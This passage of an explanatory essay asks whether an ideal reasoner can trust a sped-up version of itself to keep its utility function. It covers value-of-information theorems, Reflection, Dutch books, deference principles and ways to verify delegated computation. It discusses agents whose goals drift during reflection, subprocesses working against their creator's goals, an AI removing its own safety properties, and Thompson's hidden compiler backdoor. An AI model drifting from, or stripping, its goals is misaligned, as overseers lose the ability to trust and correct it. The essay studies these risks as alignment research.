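# Self-trust in ideal reasoners: can an agent accept a large speedup in its thinking and keep its utility function?

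## The offer: more thinking for an agent with fixed goals

In decision theory and epistemology, an agent has self-trust if it expects its later beliefs or choices to be at least as good as its present ones, judged by its present standards. People rely on self-trust whenever they put off a decision to think it over. Someone who expected an hour's reflection to leave them more confused, or wanting something else, would have reason to decide at once. Philosophers, logicians and artificial intelligence researchers have asked when an ideal reasoner is entitled to this trust. The question is clearest in an extreme case, where the agent is offered a great deal of extra thinking in very little time.

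Suppose somebody offers to run an agent much faster for a while and then return it to its ordinary speed. During the speedup, the same reasoning process takes many more steps in the same outside time. The speedup does not change the process or supply any answers. At a factor of a million, the agent would get nearly two years of thinking in one minute. Should the agent expect to come back with better knowledge and the same goals, and therefore accept?

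An agent here is anything that chooses between acts based on what it believes and wants. Its credences are its degrees of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Its utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes it wants more. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its credence that the act would lead to that outcome, and adds up the results. It picks the act with the highest total. An agent with fixed goals keeps the same utility function, though its plans and habits may change greatly.

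Suppose the agent faces a yes-or-no question in mathematics, and its credence in "yes" is 0.5. A correct answer gives it 10 units of utility, a wrong one gives 0, and abstaining gives 6. Answering now has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent abstains and gets 6. If a speedup would let it settle the question first, it would answer correctly and get 10, whether the answer was yes or no. The offer is therefore worth 10 − 6 = 4 units to the agent, which doesn't need to know in advance which answer it will find.

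### Who has anything to gain

Textbook decision theory does not allow for this gain. Its standard ideal reasoner is a Bayesian, an agent that has credences obeying the laws of probability and revises them by conditioning on its observations. Such an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience. If the answer to the mathematical question follows from axioms the agent accepts, its credence in "yes" was 0 or 1 from the start, and it collects its 10 units without the speedup.

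In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) draw the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any button presses, so observations help him only by ruling games out. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same sort of parts. She might know the exact laws and starting state of her universe and still be unsure of most of what follows from them.

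Demski and Garrabrant call Emmy's predicament logical uncertainty, which is the usual term. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes it as being unable to run arbitrary computations to completion, and concedes that "computational uncertainty" would have been a better name. That name is better here too, since a speedup lets an agent complete more computations.

The offer matters only to an agent that is ideal in some respects but short of computation. It has coherent goals and picks the act it judges best, but it has not worked everything out. The shortage that makes the offer valuable also makes it hard to assess. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a logically omniscient agent that knows its future self to be rational can already work out the policy its future self will follow. Such an agent can trust its future self without difficulty. Emmy cannot work out her accelerated self's conclusions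 in advance, because that would take the very thinking she is being offered. She has to trust that self without predicting what it will conclude. The Vingean principle makes this a general requirement that trust in a smarter successor must not depend on predicting its exact choices.

### Thinking is not evidence

Extra thinking helps the agent work out what its existing information implies, but it provides no new information. If the mathematical question were replaced with one about a coin already tossed in a locked room, the speedup would be useless. The agent's credence would stay at 0.5, and it would still abstain after two years of subjective reflection.

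Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a general version of this. Suppose each possible situation determines what the agent observes and what the right answer is. A rule for answering from observations that is right in every situation exists if and only if situations that look the same to the agent always have the same right answer. If two situations look the same but have different right answers, any calculation from the observations gives the same answer in both, so it is wrong in at least one. This holds however much computing power the agent has. Lu's example is a person who privately picks 0 or 1 as the goal. If nothing the agent can observe depends on the choice, no reasoning can guarantee recovering it, but one truthful message from the person is enough.

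Lu also separates changes to an agent's program from changes to its outside resources. A program that forwards questions to an external source can do more once that source is available, without any change to its code. A speedup, in the strict sense, changes neither the program nor the resources. Lu does not discuss speedups, but the theory's classes of solvable problems set no limit on running time, so the fast agent can solve in principle exactly what the slow one could. It benefits only by finishing more before the deadline, though that benefit can be large. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores the answers it works out in a table and looks them up later. The range of questions it can quickly answer grows without end, although it could always have computed each answer the slow way.

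Some questions stay open however long the agent thinks, even though their answers do not depend on chance. The classic example is whether a given computer program ever halts. An agent can start by guessing "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. This method changes its guess at most once and is eventually right about every program. But a "no" after a billion steps is not guaranteed to be final, and Lu shows that no general procedure, using only the same resources, can always find a point after which such guesses will not change. An agent should therefore expect that, for some questions, a speedup will give it a firmer credence but no proof. In the running example, a well-founded credence of 0.8 in one answer would make answering worth 8, which is 2 more than abstaining. With a credence below 0.6, the agent would still abstain.

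The distinction also limits how far the agent can rely on the value-of-information theorem of 1967, which gives conditions under which free evidence never makes a choice worse in expectation. The theorem is about evidence, so the agent needs a separate argument to show that free thinking comes with the same guarantee.

### The argument for accepting

The closest thing to a direct statement of that argument is in Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection*, a short reference entry from 2016. He considers an agent asking itself "what will happen if it spends another minute thinking". A chess player able to model its own mind would not spend the minute if it thought its further thinking would be aimed at losing. It cannot predict its further thoughts, so it has to judge them by something more general, such as their goal. Yudkowsky's example is one ordinary minute of thinking, whereas a speedup would give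 the agent the equivalent of many more.

No fuller published statement seems to exist. Pieced together from the surrounding literature, the case for accepting a free speedup has four premises:

1. The agent's later beliefs will be better than its present ones.
2. Its utility function will be the same.
3. Its later self will act well on those beliefs and that utility function.
4. The agent can verify that the process is what it is said to be: its own reasoning, sound, and with its goals intact.

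Therefore the agent should accept the speedup. The premises about beliefs, goals and action describe what would make the speedup good. The premise about verification concerns the agent's grounds for expecting those conditions to hold. If only verification fails, the speedup would still be good, but the agent would have no adequate reason to accept it.

**Better beliefs.** Whether more reasoning improves an agent's beliefs depends on how the agent reasons. Suppose it starts with probabilities for mathematical sentences and conditions on each sentence it proves, as a Bayesian would condition on an observation. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so the agent's starting point does not contain a single correct hypothesis. As the agent proves more, its probabilities swing wildly instead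 of settling on sensible estimates, and a speedup only makes them swing faster.

A simpler danger is that the process is unsound and the agent returns sure of a falsehood. If this happens with probability *e*, the speedup in the running example is worth 10(1 − *e*), which beats abstaining as long as *e* is below 0.4. The threshold is this high because an agent that answers wrongly loses only the prize.

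**The same goals.** A change of goals is a much more expensive failure. An agent that comes back wanting something else may do more than botch one question, since it now has everything it learned to use for other ends. Let *q* be the probability of this, and let the outcome be worth −20 by the agent's present goals. Accepting then has an expected utility of

(1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × (−20) = 10 − 30*q*.

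The agent should accept only if this exceeds the 6 it gets by abstaining, so *q* must be below 2/15, or about 13 per cent. The offer is worth 7 at *q* = 0.1, so the agent should accept, but only 4 at *q* = 0.2, so it should refuse. The threshold falls quickly as the possible damage grows. If the changed agent could do harm worth −200, *q* would have to be below 4/210, a little under 2 per cent.

The −20 is the present agent's valuation, so it doesn't matter that the changed agent would be content with its new goals. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, makes a similar point about people. Someone who hears that enough reflection would lead them to value some crystalline structure above all else does not then start to value it. Torges distinguishes learning (coming to more accurate beliefs) from becoming (changing what one values). On this view, AI can greatly speed up human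 learning, but people's values change only as they live through the change themselves.

That offers little reassurance to an agent that wants only to learn. The person's values stay in place because somebody else did the reflecting. An agent that accepts a speedup does all the reflecting itself, and two years of reflection may be long enough to change its values as well as what it knows.

Demski and Garrabrant add less human routes to the same failure. An agent may set up a subordinate process to pursue a subgoal, and that process may then work against the agent's own goal. Better knowledge may also unsettle the utility function itself, by revealing that the things the agent values have no place in its improved picture of the world, so that it has to decide again what its goals refer to. An agent in Emmy's position can also alter itself, which is why Demski says in *Understanding Trust* that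 an AI system must both start out with the right properties and have no motive to remove them.

Good beliefs and the right goals do not guarantee a good choice. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and spends a set amount of time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

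With a short search, the agent finds no such proof and takes the ten dollars. With a long enough search, it proves that taking the ten would get it nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is correct. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, and "I take the ten" is false because this agent takes the five. The proof exists because of Löb's theorem: if a suitable system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Let P be the statement that the five yields 5 and the ten yields 0. If P were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the five, making P true. The agent's system can prove this implication, so it also proves P.

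This agent is deliberately crude, and the example does not show that better agents would do the same. But here extra thinking leads the agent to get five dollars instead of ten, and further thinking does not repair the error, even though all of the extra thinking is sound and serves an unchanged goal.

The agent might try to verify the accelerated process by testing it on questions whose answers it already knows. Lu gives a small example of how little such tests can establish. It uses two rules that take whole numbers written in binary. The first outputs 1 when exactly one of the two lowest digits is a 1, and the second outputs the third-lowest digit. Both rules give 0, 1 and 1 on the inputs 3, 5 and 6, so passing those three tests doesn't show which rule is running. On the input 1, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0.

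In that example, a better third test distinguishes the rules, but only because the tester knows in advance what family of rules to expect. Lu proves that for arbitrary programs, no general procedure can always supply a finite list of tests that tells them apart, even when there are just two candidates. An agent looking at a machine that somebody else built is probably closer to facing arbitrary programs than a known family of rules.

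The agent does not need certainty, however. In the running example it needs grounds for a *q* below 2/15, and the better those grounds are, the more of the 4 units it can expect to keep. If it cannot inspect the process and can do no better than even odds, accepting is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and it should refuse. If *q* is 0.3, it should again refuse and keep its 6. With a perfectly reliable check on whether its goals will survive, it could accept in the 70 per cent of cases where they do and refuse in the rest, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2.8 units for the check, more than half of the 4 units it could gain from the speedup.

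## 1967 to 2021: when an agent should want its future opinion

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it decides. He was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse. One estimate of the horse's chances might use only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another might use everything the bettor knows. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, each estimate is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is unclear why the bettor should prefer the fuller one. Good answered that the fuller one leads to better choices. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, but most of the later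 literature starts from Good.

### Free evidence

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts Aⱼ without knowing which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act Aⱼ when Hᵢ is true. If the agent decides at once, its expected utility is

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Now let the agent first make a free observation with possible results Eₖ. After seeing Eₖ it will have the credences P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) and will pick the best act by those. Its present expectation for this course is

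Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ = Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

The value of deciding at once, split up by result, is

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

The last two expressions differ only in whether the agent picks an act separately for each result or picks one act for all of them. Picking separately never does worse, because a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums. The gain is zero only if the same act is best for every result.

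In the running example, a correct answer is worth 10, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 6. The agent starts with a credence of 0.5. Suppose a free test favours "yes" and "no" equally often, and the answer it favours is right 80 per cent of the time. The table shows what each act contributes to expected utility under each result.

| Act | Test favours "yes" | Test favours "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
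| Answer "yes" | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Answer "no" | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Abstain | 3 | 3 | 6 |

An agent that decides at once gets 6, the best total, while one that looks first takes the best entry in each column and gets 4 + 4 = 8.

The proof rests on five assumptions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out most of them and supplies the counterexamples.

1. The observation costs nothing.
2. The act and the true hypothesis settle the outcome, and observing changes neither. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to make sure that it is.
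3. The agent is certain that it will condition on what it observes. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" to make him condition on the opposite of the true result.
4. The agent is certain that it will then choose the best act. A compulsive loser might learn correctly and pick the worst one.
5. The agent's utility function is the same before and after.

The assumption that the utility function stays fixed is easy to miss because it appears only in the proof's notation, which uses the same numbers uᵢⱼ before and after the observation. If the agent's utilities changed, it would choose the act that maximized the new ones. That act would no longer be the maximum by the original numbers, so the inequality would fail. Because Good's theorem assumes fixed utilities, it cannot help to show that an agent keeps its goals through a speedup.

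How far the theorem extends beyond its assumptions is disputed. According to *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the unqualified claim that an informed decision is always at least as good as an uninformed one is plainly false. Wheeler describes the traditional Bayesian reply that learning involves a hidden loss of utility in every apparent exception. The most important exceptions for an agent considering a speedup are cases where knowing more puts it at a strategic disadvantage because other parties respond to what it knows.

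### What a calculation is worth

Good also considered probabilities that change through thought alone. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes may revise their estimate of a move without seeing anything new on the board. Good called such probabilities dynamic, and in 1968 he proposed guiding a chess program's search by how much each piece of searching should improve the choice of move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea from the late 1980s and applied it to the game of Othello. Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do.

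*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives the modern form of the definition. The agent has credences about the utility of each act and about the result of each computation it could run. It treats a result it has not yet computed like an observation it has not yet made. The value of one computation is the expected utility of the best act after the result, minus the expected utility of the best act now, minus the utility lost to computing. The agent's net utility from a whole course of thinking is the expected utility of its final choice minus the utility lost to all the steps.

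A series of steps can be valuable even when a single step is worthless. Suppose each step of a calculation points to the right answer with probability 0.6, independently of the others. After one step the agent's credence in the favoured answer is 0.6, so answering has an expected utility of 6, the same as abstaining. After two steps, both point to the right answer with probability 0.36, both point to the wrong one with probability 0.16, and they disagree with probability 0.48. The agent answers when they agree and abstains when they don't, for an expected utility of 0.36 × 10 + 0.48 × 6 = 6.48. If each step reduces utility by 0.1, the agent nets 6.28. An agent that looked only one step ahead would never start. Hay and colleagues prove that looking only one step ahead can only make an agent stop too early, because whenever such an agent would run another computation, an agent following the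 best possible rule would too.

They also show that, under the best rule, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. In the running example, perfect information is worth 4 and each step loses 0.1, so the limit is 40 steps. If that loss comes only from the passage of outside time, a millionfold speedup divides the loss per step by a million and raises the limit to 40 million. Long calculations that the agent would have been right to skip at its ordinary speed can then be worth doing.

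Skyrms points out that an agent that always accepts more free information before acting will never act if there is always more available. The same could happen if thinking were free, but a speedup with a fixed end avoids this.

The definition of the value of computation assumes that the agent has sensible credences about its computations and will condition correctly on the results. It therefore gives the value of a calculation to an agent that already trusts its own calculations. To evaluate a speedup, the agent also needs some condition that the opinion it will have afterward must meet.

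### Reflection and the bookmaker

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed such a condition in 1984 and named it Reflection. Suppose an agent asks how likely A is on the assumption that its later credence in A will be *r*. Its answer should be *r*:

P(A | my later credence in A is *r*) = *r*.

Averaging over the possible values of *r* gives the weaker rule that the agent's present credence should equal the expected value of its later credence. This weaker rule often goes by the same name.

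Skyrms shows that Good's theorem assumes only Reflection about how the agent's beliefs will change, whether the change comes from an experiment or from thinking. Let V(*p*) be the highest expected utility available at credence *p*, which in the running example is the largest of 10*p*, 10(1 − *p*) and 6. A graph of V is flat in the middle and rises towards both ends. Because it never curves downwards, the average of V over several credences is at least V at their average. Under Reflection, the agent's expected later credence equals its present one, so it expects to do at least as well by thinking first. If its credence will end up at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, it can expect 9 instead of 6.

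The full principle matters here, not just the rule about averages. Suppose an agent will finish thinking with a credence of 0.55 in one answer or the other, and it is calibrated, so it is right 55 per cent of the time at that credence. Answering would be worth 5.5, so it abstains, gets 6 and loses nothing by having thought. Now suppose it will instead be certain of one answer but still right only 55 per cent of the time. It answers and gets 5.5 on average, half a unit less than if it had refused to think. Its later credence in "yes" will be 1 or 0 with equal probability, which averages to its present 0.5, so it obeys the rule about averages. But it violates the full principle, because its present credence in "yes", given that it will become certain of "yes", is only 0.55.

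Reflection also implies that if an agent is certain now that further thinking will leave it with a credence of 0.9, its credence should already be 0.9. Extra thinking is therefore useful only if the agent does not know what it will conclude.

Van Fraassen's argument for the principle was a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds fair one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. The strategy goes back to David Lewis, who used bets at different times against agents that revise their beliefs by any rule other than conditioning, as *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts. Consider the agent that expects to come back sure but right only 55 per cent of the time. A bookmaker who knows no more than the agent makes three trades with it:

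- Before the speedup, the bookmaker buys from the agent a ticket that pays 10 if the answer is "yes". The price is 5.5, and the trade is off unless the agent comes back sure of "yes".
- Also before the speedup, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays 4.5 if the agent comes back sure of "yes". The price is 2.25.
- If the agent does come back sure of "yes", the bookmaker sells it a ticket that pays 10 if the answer is "yes", for 10.

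Every price is fair by the agent's credences at the time. The payments on the two 10-unit tickets cancel, which leaves the following.

| Trade | Comes back sure of "yes" | Comes back sure of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the first ticket | +5.5 | 0 |
| Bets on coming back sure of "yes" | +2.25 | −2.25 |
| Buys the ticket back | −10 | 0 |
| Total | −2.25 | −2.25 |

The agent loses 2.25 whatever the answer is. It could avoid this loss by becoming certain now that whatever it later feels sure of will be true. But then it would accept the speedup, end up overconfident, and get 5.5 instead of 6.

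The philosopher David Christensen raised this kind of objection in 1991 with the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who has just taken it should expect to be nearly certain in an hour that they can fly, but this gives them no reason to believe it now, even if they assume the drug will make them confident. The bookmaker can still make money by betting with them before the drug takes effect and again afterwards. Skyrms uses the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless. Ulysses sensibly distrusts that future opinion and arranges not to be able to act on it. Van Fraassen (1995) treated such cases as foreseen periods of dysfunction and argued for a more general form of Reflection that did not depend on Dutch books.

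Briggs (2009) explains in *Distorted Reflection* that an agent should obey Reflection only if it is certain that it will condition on true evidence. Given that certainty, the principle follows from the probability calculus and a few idealizations. The agent's present credence conditional on each result that would bring its later credence to *r* is already *r*, so its credence given that some such result occurs is also *r*. The drug taker and Ulysses lack this certainty. Briggs also shows that an approximate version of Reflection holds when an agent is nearly certain.

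Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes a contradiction is incoherent, while someone who only believes that they believe a contradiction may be coherent but wrong about themselves. On this account, the Dutch book against the drug taker exposes self-doubt, which can be entirely reasonable, rather than a contradiction in the person's beliefs, because it bets against their expected future mistakes. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that Briggs's test for telling them apart counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Even so, the drug case shows that a guaranteed loss across two times need not be the earlier agent's fault.

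An agent considering a speedup does not quite meet Briggs's condition, even when nothing goes wrong. The probability calculus assumes logical omniscience, which this agent lacks. It therefore needs another reason to expect that claims it later gives a credence of 0.9 will be true nine times in ten.

### Letting the later opinion decide

Reflection also fails when no drugs are involved, because even a careful agent may finish two years of thinking unsure whether it reasoned well. Dorst, in *Evidence*, calls such an agent's opinion modest, and shows that nobody can obey Reflection towards an opinion that might be modest.

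In Dorst's example, you and Imani have the same evidence, and one of you holds the opinion it supports. Imani is certain that she is the one, and you are 50-50. If the supported opinion assigns credence 0.5 to Imani being the one, Reflection tells you to adopt that credence. But only you have a credence of 0.5, so in that case you hold the supported opinion, and your credence that Imani does should be 0.

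Dorst replaces Reflection with a principle called Trust. In its simple form it is

P(A | the other opinion's credence in A is at least *t*) ≥ *t*.

Learning that a good judge's credence in A is exactly 0.5 can count against A, because it rules out the cases in which the judge was more confident. Learning that the credence is at least 0.5 rules out only the cases in which the judge was less confident. Dorst's full principle applies the same rule after any further information.

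An agent can satisfy simple Trust towards a later self that it knows to be somewhat overconfident. Suppose the agent in the running example will come back with a credence in "yes" of 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0, each with probability one quarter. When it is sure of an answer, it is always right. When it gives an answer 0.7, it is right only 55 per cent of the time. Reflection fails at 0.7, but the answer is "yes" in 77.5 per cent of the cases where the later credence in "yes" is at least 0.7. In half of all cases the later self answers when it should have abstained, and loses half a unit on average compared with abstaining. In the other half it gains 4. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 7.75, so the agent should still let it decide. The post *local trust* describes a similar case, in which you do best to let an overconfident adviser choose for you whatever the payoffs, though you would not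 adopt her credences.

Being better informed is not enough to earn this trust. A 2016 draft of Dorst's paper discusses a clock with one hand, twelve possible positions and no markings. Suppose that after a glimpse you can be sure only that the hand is within one position of where it really is, and you give each of those three positions a credence of 1/3. If the hand is at 2, you think it is at 1, 2 or 3, so your credence that the number is odd is 2/3. If it is at 3, your credence that the number is even is 2/3. The glimpse narrows twelve possibilities to three, but you always end up with a credence of 2/3 in the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. If you were offered the running example's payoffs on that question, you would answer after the glimpse and get 0. Trust rules this case out, so Dorst takes it as a sign that the evidence is misdescribed.

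*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that to defer to an opinion is to prefer that it make every decision for you, whatever the options and payoffs. This condition, called Value, separates cases that the rule about averages confuses. Suppose your present credence in "yes" is 0.5. If the answer is "yes", your later self will have credence 0.9 in "yes", and if the answer is "no", it will have credence 0.8 in "no". It will answer correctly either way, so you should let it decide. Yet its expected credence in "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which does not match yours. Now suppose it will instead have credence 0.8 in whichever answer is wrong. It will always answer wrongly, yet its expected credence in "yes" is exactly 0.5, the same as yours.

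The later self that gives the true answer a credence of 0.9 or 0.8 is also modest. If it knew how its credences varied with the truth and were certain of its own credence, it could work out the answer with certainty. Dorst and colleagues' proposal allows for an opinion that lacks such complete self-knowledge.

Trust is slightly too weak to guarantee Value. In Dorst and colleagues' counterexample, an agent has credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 in three possibilities. A bet pays 29, −3 and −13 in those possibilities respectively, so the agent expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. The adviser holds one of three possible opinions, and would accept the bet under any of them because each makes it look favourable. The agent should therefore keep this decision for itself, even though it satisfies Trust about every proposition.

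The repair is to apply the principle to estimates of quantities as well as to credences. Under Total Trust, for any quantity X and any threshold *t*,

E(X | the other opinion's estimate of X is at least *t*) ≥ *t*,

where E is the agent's own expectation. Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies Total Trust exactly when it satisfies Value.

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose Total Trust fails, so that for some quantity X and threshold *t*, your estimate of X, given that the adviser's estimate is at least *t*, is below *t*. Now let the adviser choose between receiving X and receiving a fixed sum that is just under *t* but above your estimate. The adviser takes X in exactly the cases where you expect it to be worth less than the fixed sum, so you would rather take the fixed sum yourself. For the other direction, the proof starts with a decision you would rather keep and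 finds a quantity and a threshold at which Total Trust fails.

An agent totally trusts an opinion if and only if it expects that opinion's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss (a Dutch book) by offering it one set of options now and another later, each including the option not to bet, if and only if the agent does not totally trust its future opinion.

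By this test, an agent that totally trusts the opinion it will have after a speedup should accept the speedup, whatever decisions it faces afterwards, provided that its later self judges outcomes by the present utility function and acts on that judgement. The agent need not predict its conclusions, and it need not expect to be certain of them or of having reasoned well. Dorst explicitly excludes the remaining dangers, which are what the agent gives up to get the evidence, mistakes in using it, and changes in values that it might cause.

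Total Trust is a relation between the agent's present credences and the credences it expects to have. The theorem doesn't require the present credences to be well founded. Suppose two agents are each convinced that a speedup will give them the right answer. The first agent's speedup does this, but the second's will leave it sure of an answer that is right 55 per cent of the time. Both agents satisfy Total Trust, and both are right to accept given their present credences. Both expect to get 10, but the second gets 5.5 on average.

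More thinking does not remove the problem. Skyrms shows that if an agent obeys Reflection at every stage of an endless series of learning, it assigns probability one to its credences converging. But the reasoner that Demski and Garrabrant describe, whose credences in mathematical sentences swing as it proves more theorems, could also assign probability one to this and be wrong. Logical inductors, introduced in 2016, are one attempt to build a reasoner with better grounds for trusting its later beliefs.

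The second agent could quickly discover that its machine is unreliable by trying it on a hundred questions with known answers. The agent would be sure of its answer every time and wrong about 45 times. But a speedup is most valuable on questions that nobody has settled, and a test like this can't include those.

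## 1984 to 2026: checking the machine that does the thinking

An agent that cannot test a fast machine on the questions it cares about could try to inspect the machine instead. It wants to know that the machine will run the agent's own program from the agent's state, and that nobody will add anything to the inputs or the returned state. Computer scientists have long studied this problem for people who have strangers run their computations. They were not considering an agent's speedup, so applying their results to the offer is an inference.

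### Reading the source code

Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed why reading a program is not enough to check it. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the binary code that a machine runs. The compiler is itself a program that an earlier compiler has to translate.

Thompson began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source, and noted that such a program can carry any amount of extra material. He then showed that a compiler can retain something its source no longer contains. To add a new symbol for the vertical tab, a programmer first writes the tab's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler recognises the symbol, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself. Each later compiler gets the number from the binary of the previous one.

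Thompson hid a back door in the same way. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his choosing. A second alteration made the compiler add both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, he could delete both from the source. Anyone who then read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but recompiling everything from that clean source would restore the back door.

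Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work in the layers below the compiler, down to the hardware microcode, where it would be harder to detect. According to the programming notes *Trusting Trust*, he carried out the attack internally, and somebody noticed it only because a mistake made the compiler's binary grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

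A suspicious user can test a compiler by compiling its source with an unrelated compiler, using the result to compile the same source again, and comparing this second binary with the one the suspect compiler produces from that source. The two should match exactly. The test only helps if the unrelated compiler does not have the same back door, and it does not check the hardware. An agent that reads the source code on somebody else's fast machine may find its own program there, line for line, while the machine runs something different.

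### What Rice's theorem rules out

The agent could examine the binary instead, but Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, limits what it can learn this way. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

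The proof uses the fact that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose a test could always determine whether a program will ever print "attack". For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P silently and then prints "attack". The new program prints it exactly when P halts, so the test would decide whether P halts, which is impossible. The same kind of argument applies to the property "never acts against its original goals".

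Despite the theorem, people can prove things about a particular program, especially one designed with a proof in mind. An example is SampCert, which generates the random noise that protects individuals' privacy in published statistics. Lean (2026), the project behind a language for computer-checked proofs, reports that SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof and that Amazon's cloud service uses it. Users still have to trust the custom tool that translates the proved program into the one Amazon runs, so Thompson's problem remains, but it is confined to that tool.

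The theorem also doesn't apply to a single run of fixed length. An agent can find out whether a given program turns a given input into a given output within a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps. This would tell the agent whether the machine ran its program faithfully, but repeating two years of thinking at ordinary speed takes two years.

### Checking a run without repeating it

In 2008 three cryptographers found a way for a slow computer, the verifier, to check a long computation by a fast one, the prover, without redoing it. The full version is Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*. Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit, a stack of layers of simple additions and multiplications in which each operation takes two values from the layer before it. It works backwards from the output:

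1. The prover states the output.
2. The protocol encodes the values in each layer as a polynomial. The prover's claim about the output becomes a claim about one point on the last layer's polynomial.
3. The value at that point is a weighted sum of terms that depend on the layer before. A procedure called sumcheck reduces the claim about this sum to claims about two points on the earlier layer's polynomial, and a further exchange reduces those to one.
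4. The two sides repeat this, layer by layer, until they reach the input. The verifier knows the input, so it computes the last point itself and compares.

The verifier does most of its checking with sumcheck, and a small example shows how sumcheck catches a false claim. Suppose the prover must add up g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The correct sum is 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, but the prover reports 12.

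- The verifier asks for the sum over y, written as a formula in x. The true formula is 5x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To match its claim of 12, the prover has to send a false one, such as 6x + 3.
- The verifier picks a random x, say 10. The false formula gives 63 where the true one gives 53, so the prover must now defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 63.
- The verifier asks for g(10, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 13y + 20, but the prover needs values that add up to 63, so it sends 23y + 20.
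- The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 181. The verifier works out g(10, 7) = 111 for itself and rejects the claim.

A false claim goes undetected only if the verifier picks a number at which the prover's false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight-line formulas agree at no more than one number. If the verifier picks from about two billion numbers, the prover's chance of success over both rounds is at most about one in a billion. Here the verifier could have added up the four terms itself, but a sum over 40 such variables has about a trillion terms, and checking it takes only 40 rounds.

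For a circuit with *S* operations in *d* layers and an input of length *n*, the prover's time is polynomial in *S*. The verifier's time is *n* multiplied by a polynomial in *d* and log *S*. The verifier always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2. Forty independent repetitions reduce that probability to less than one in a trillion. The guarantee holds however much computing power a dishonest prover has, so an agent can rely on it even when checking a machine a million times faster than itself.

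The dependence on *d* is a drawback for this agent because a long train of thought, in which each step builds on the one before, makes a very deep circuit, and the verifier saves less as the depth grows. Goldwasser and colleagues describe later schemes in which the verifier's time grows only with the logarithm of the length of the run. Those schemes rest on cryptographic assumptions, so they are secure only against provers too weak to break the cryptography.

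A speedup weakens that kind of security, but not necessarily by much. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a cryptographic system for proving that a language model was run as claimed. Its bound on the chance of a successful forgery is 2⁻¹⁰³ times the number of cryptographic operations the cheater can try. For a cheater that can try 2⁶⁰, the bound is 2⁻⁴³. A cheater a million times faster can try about 2⁸⁰, which raises the bound to 2⁻²³, or roughly one in eight million.

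### What the proofs cost

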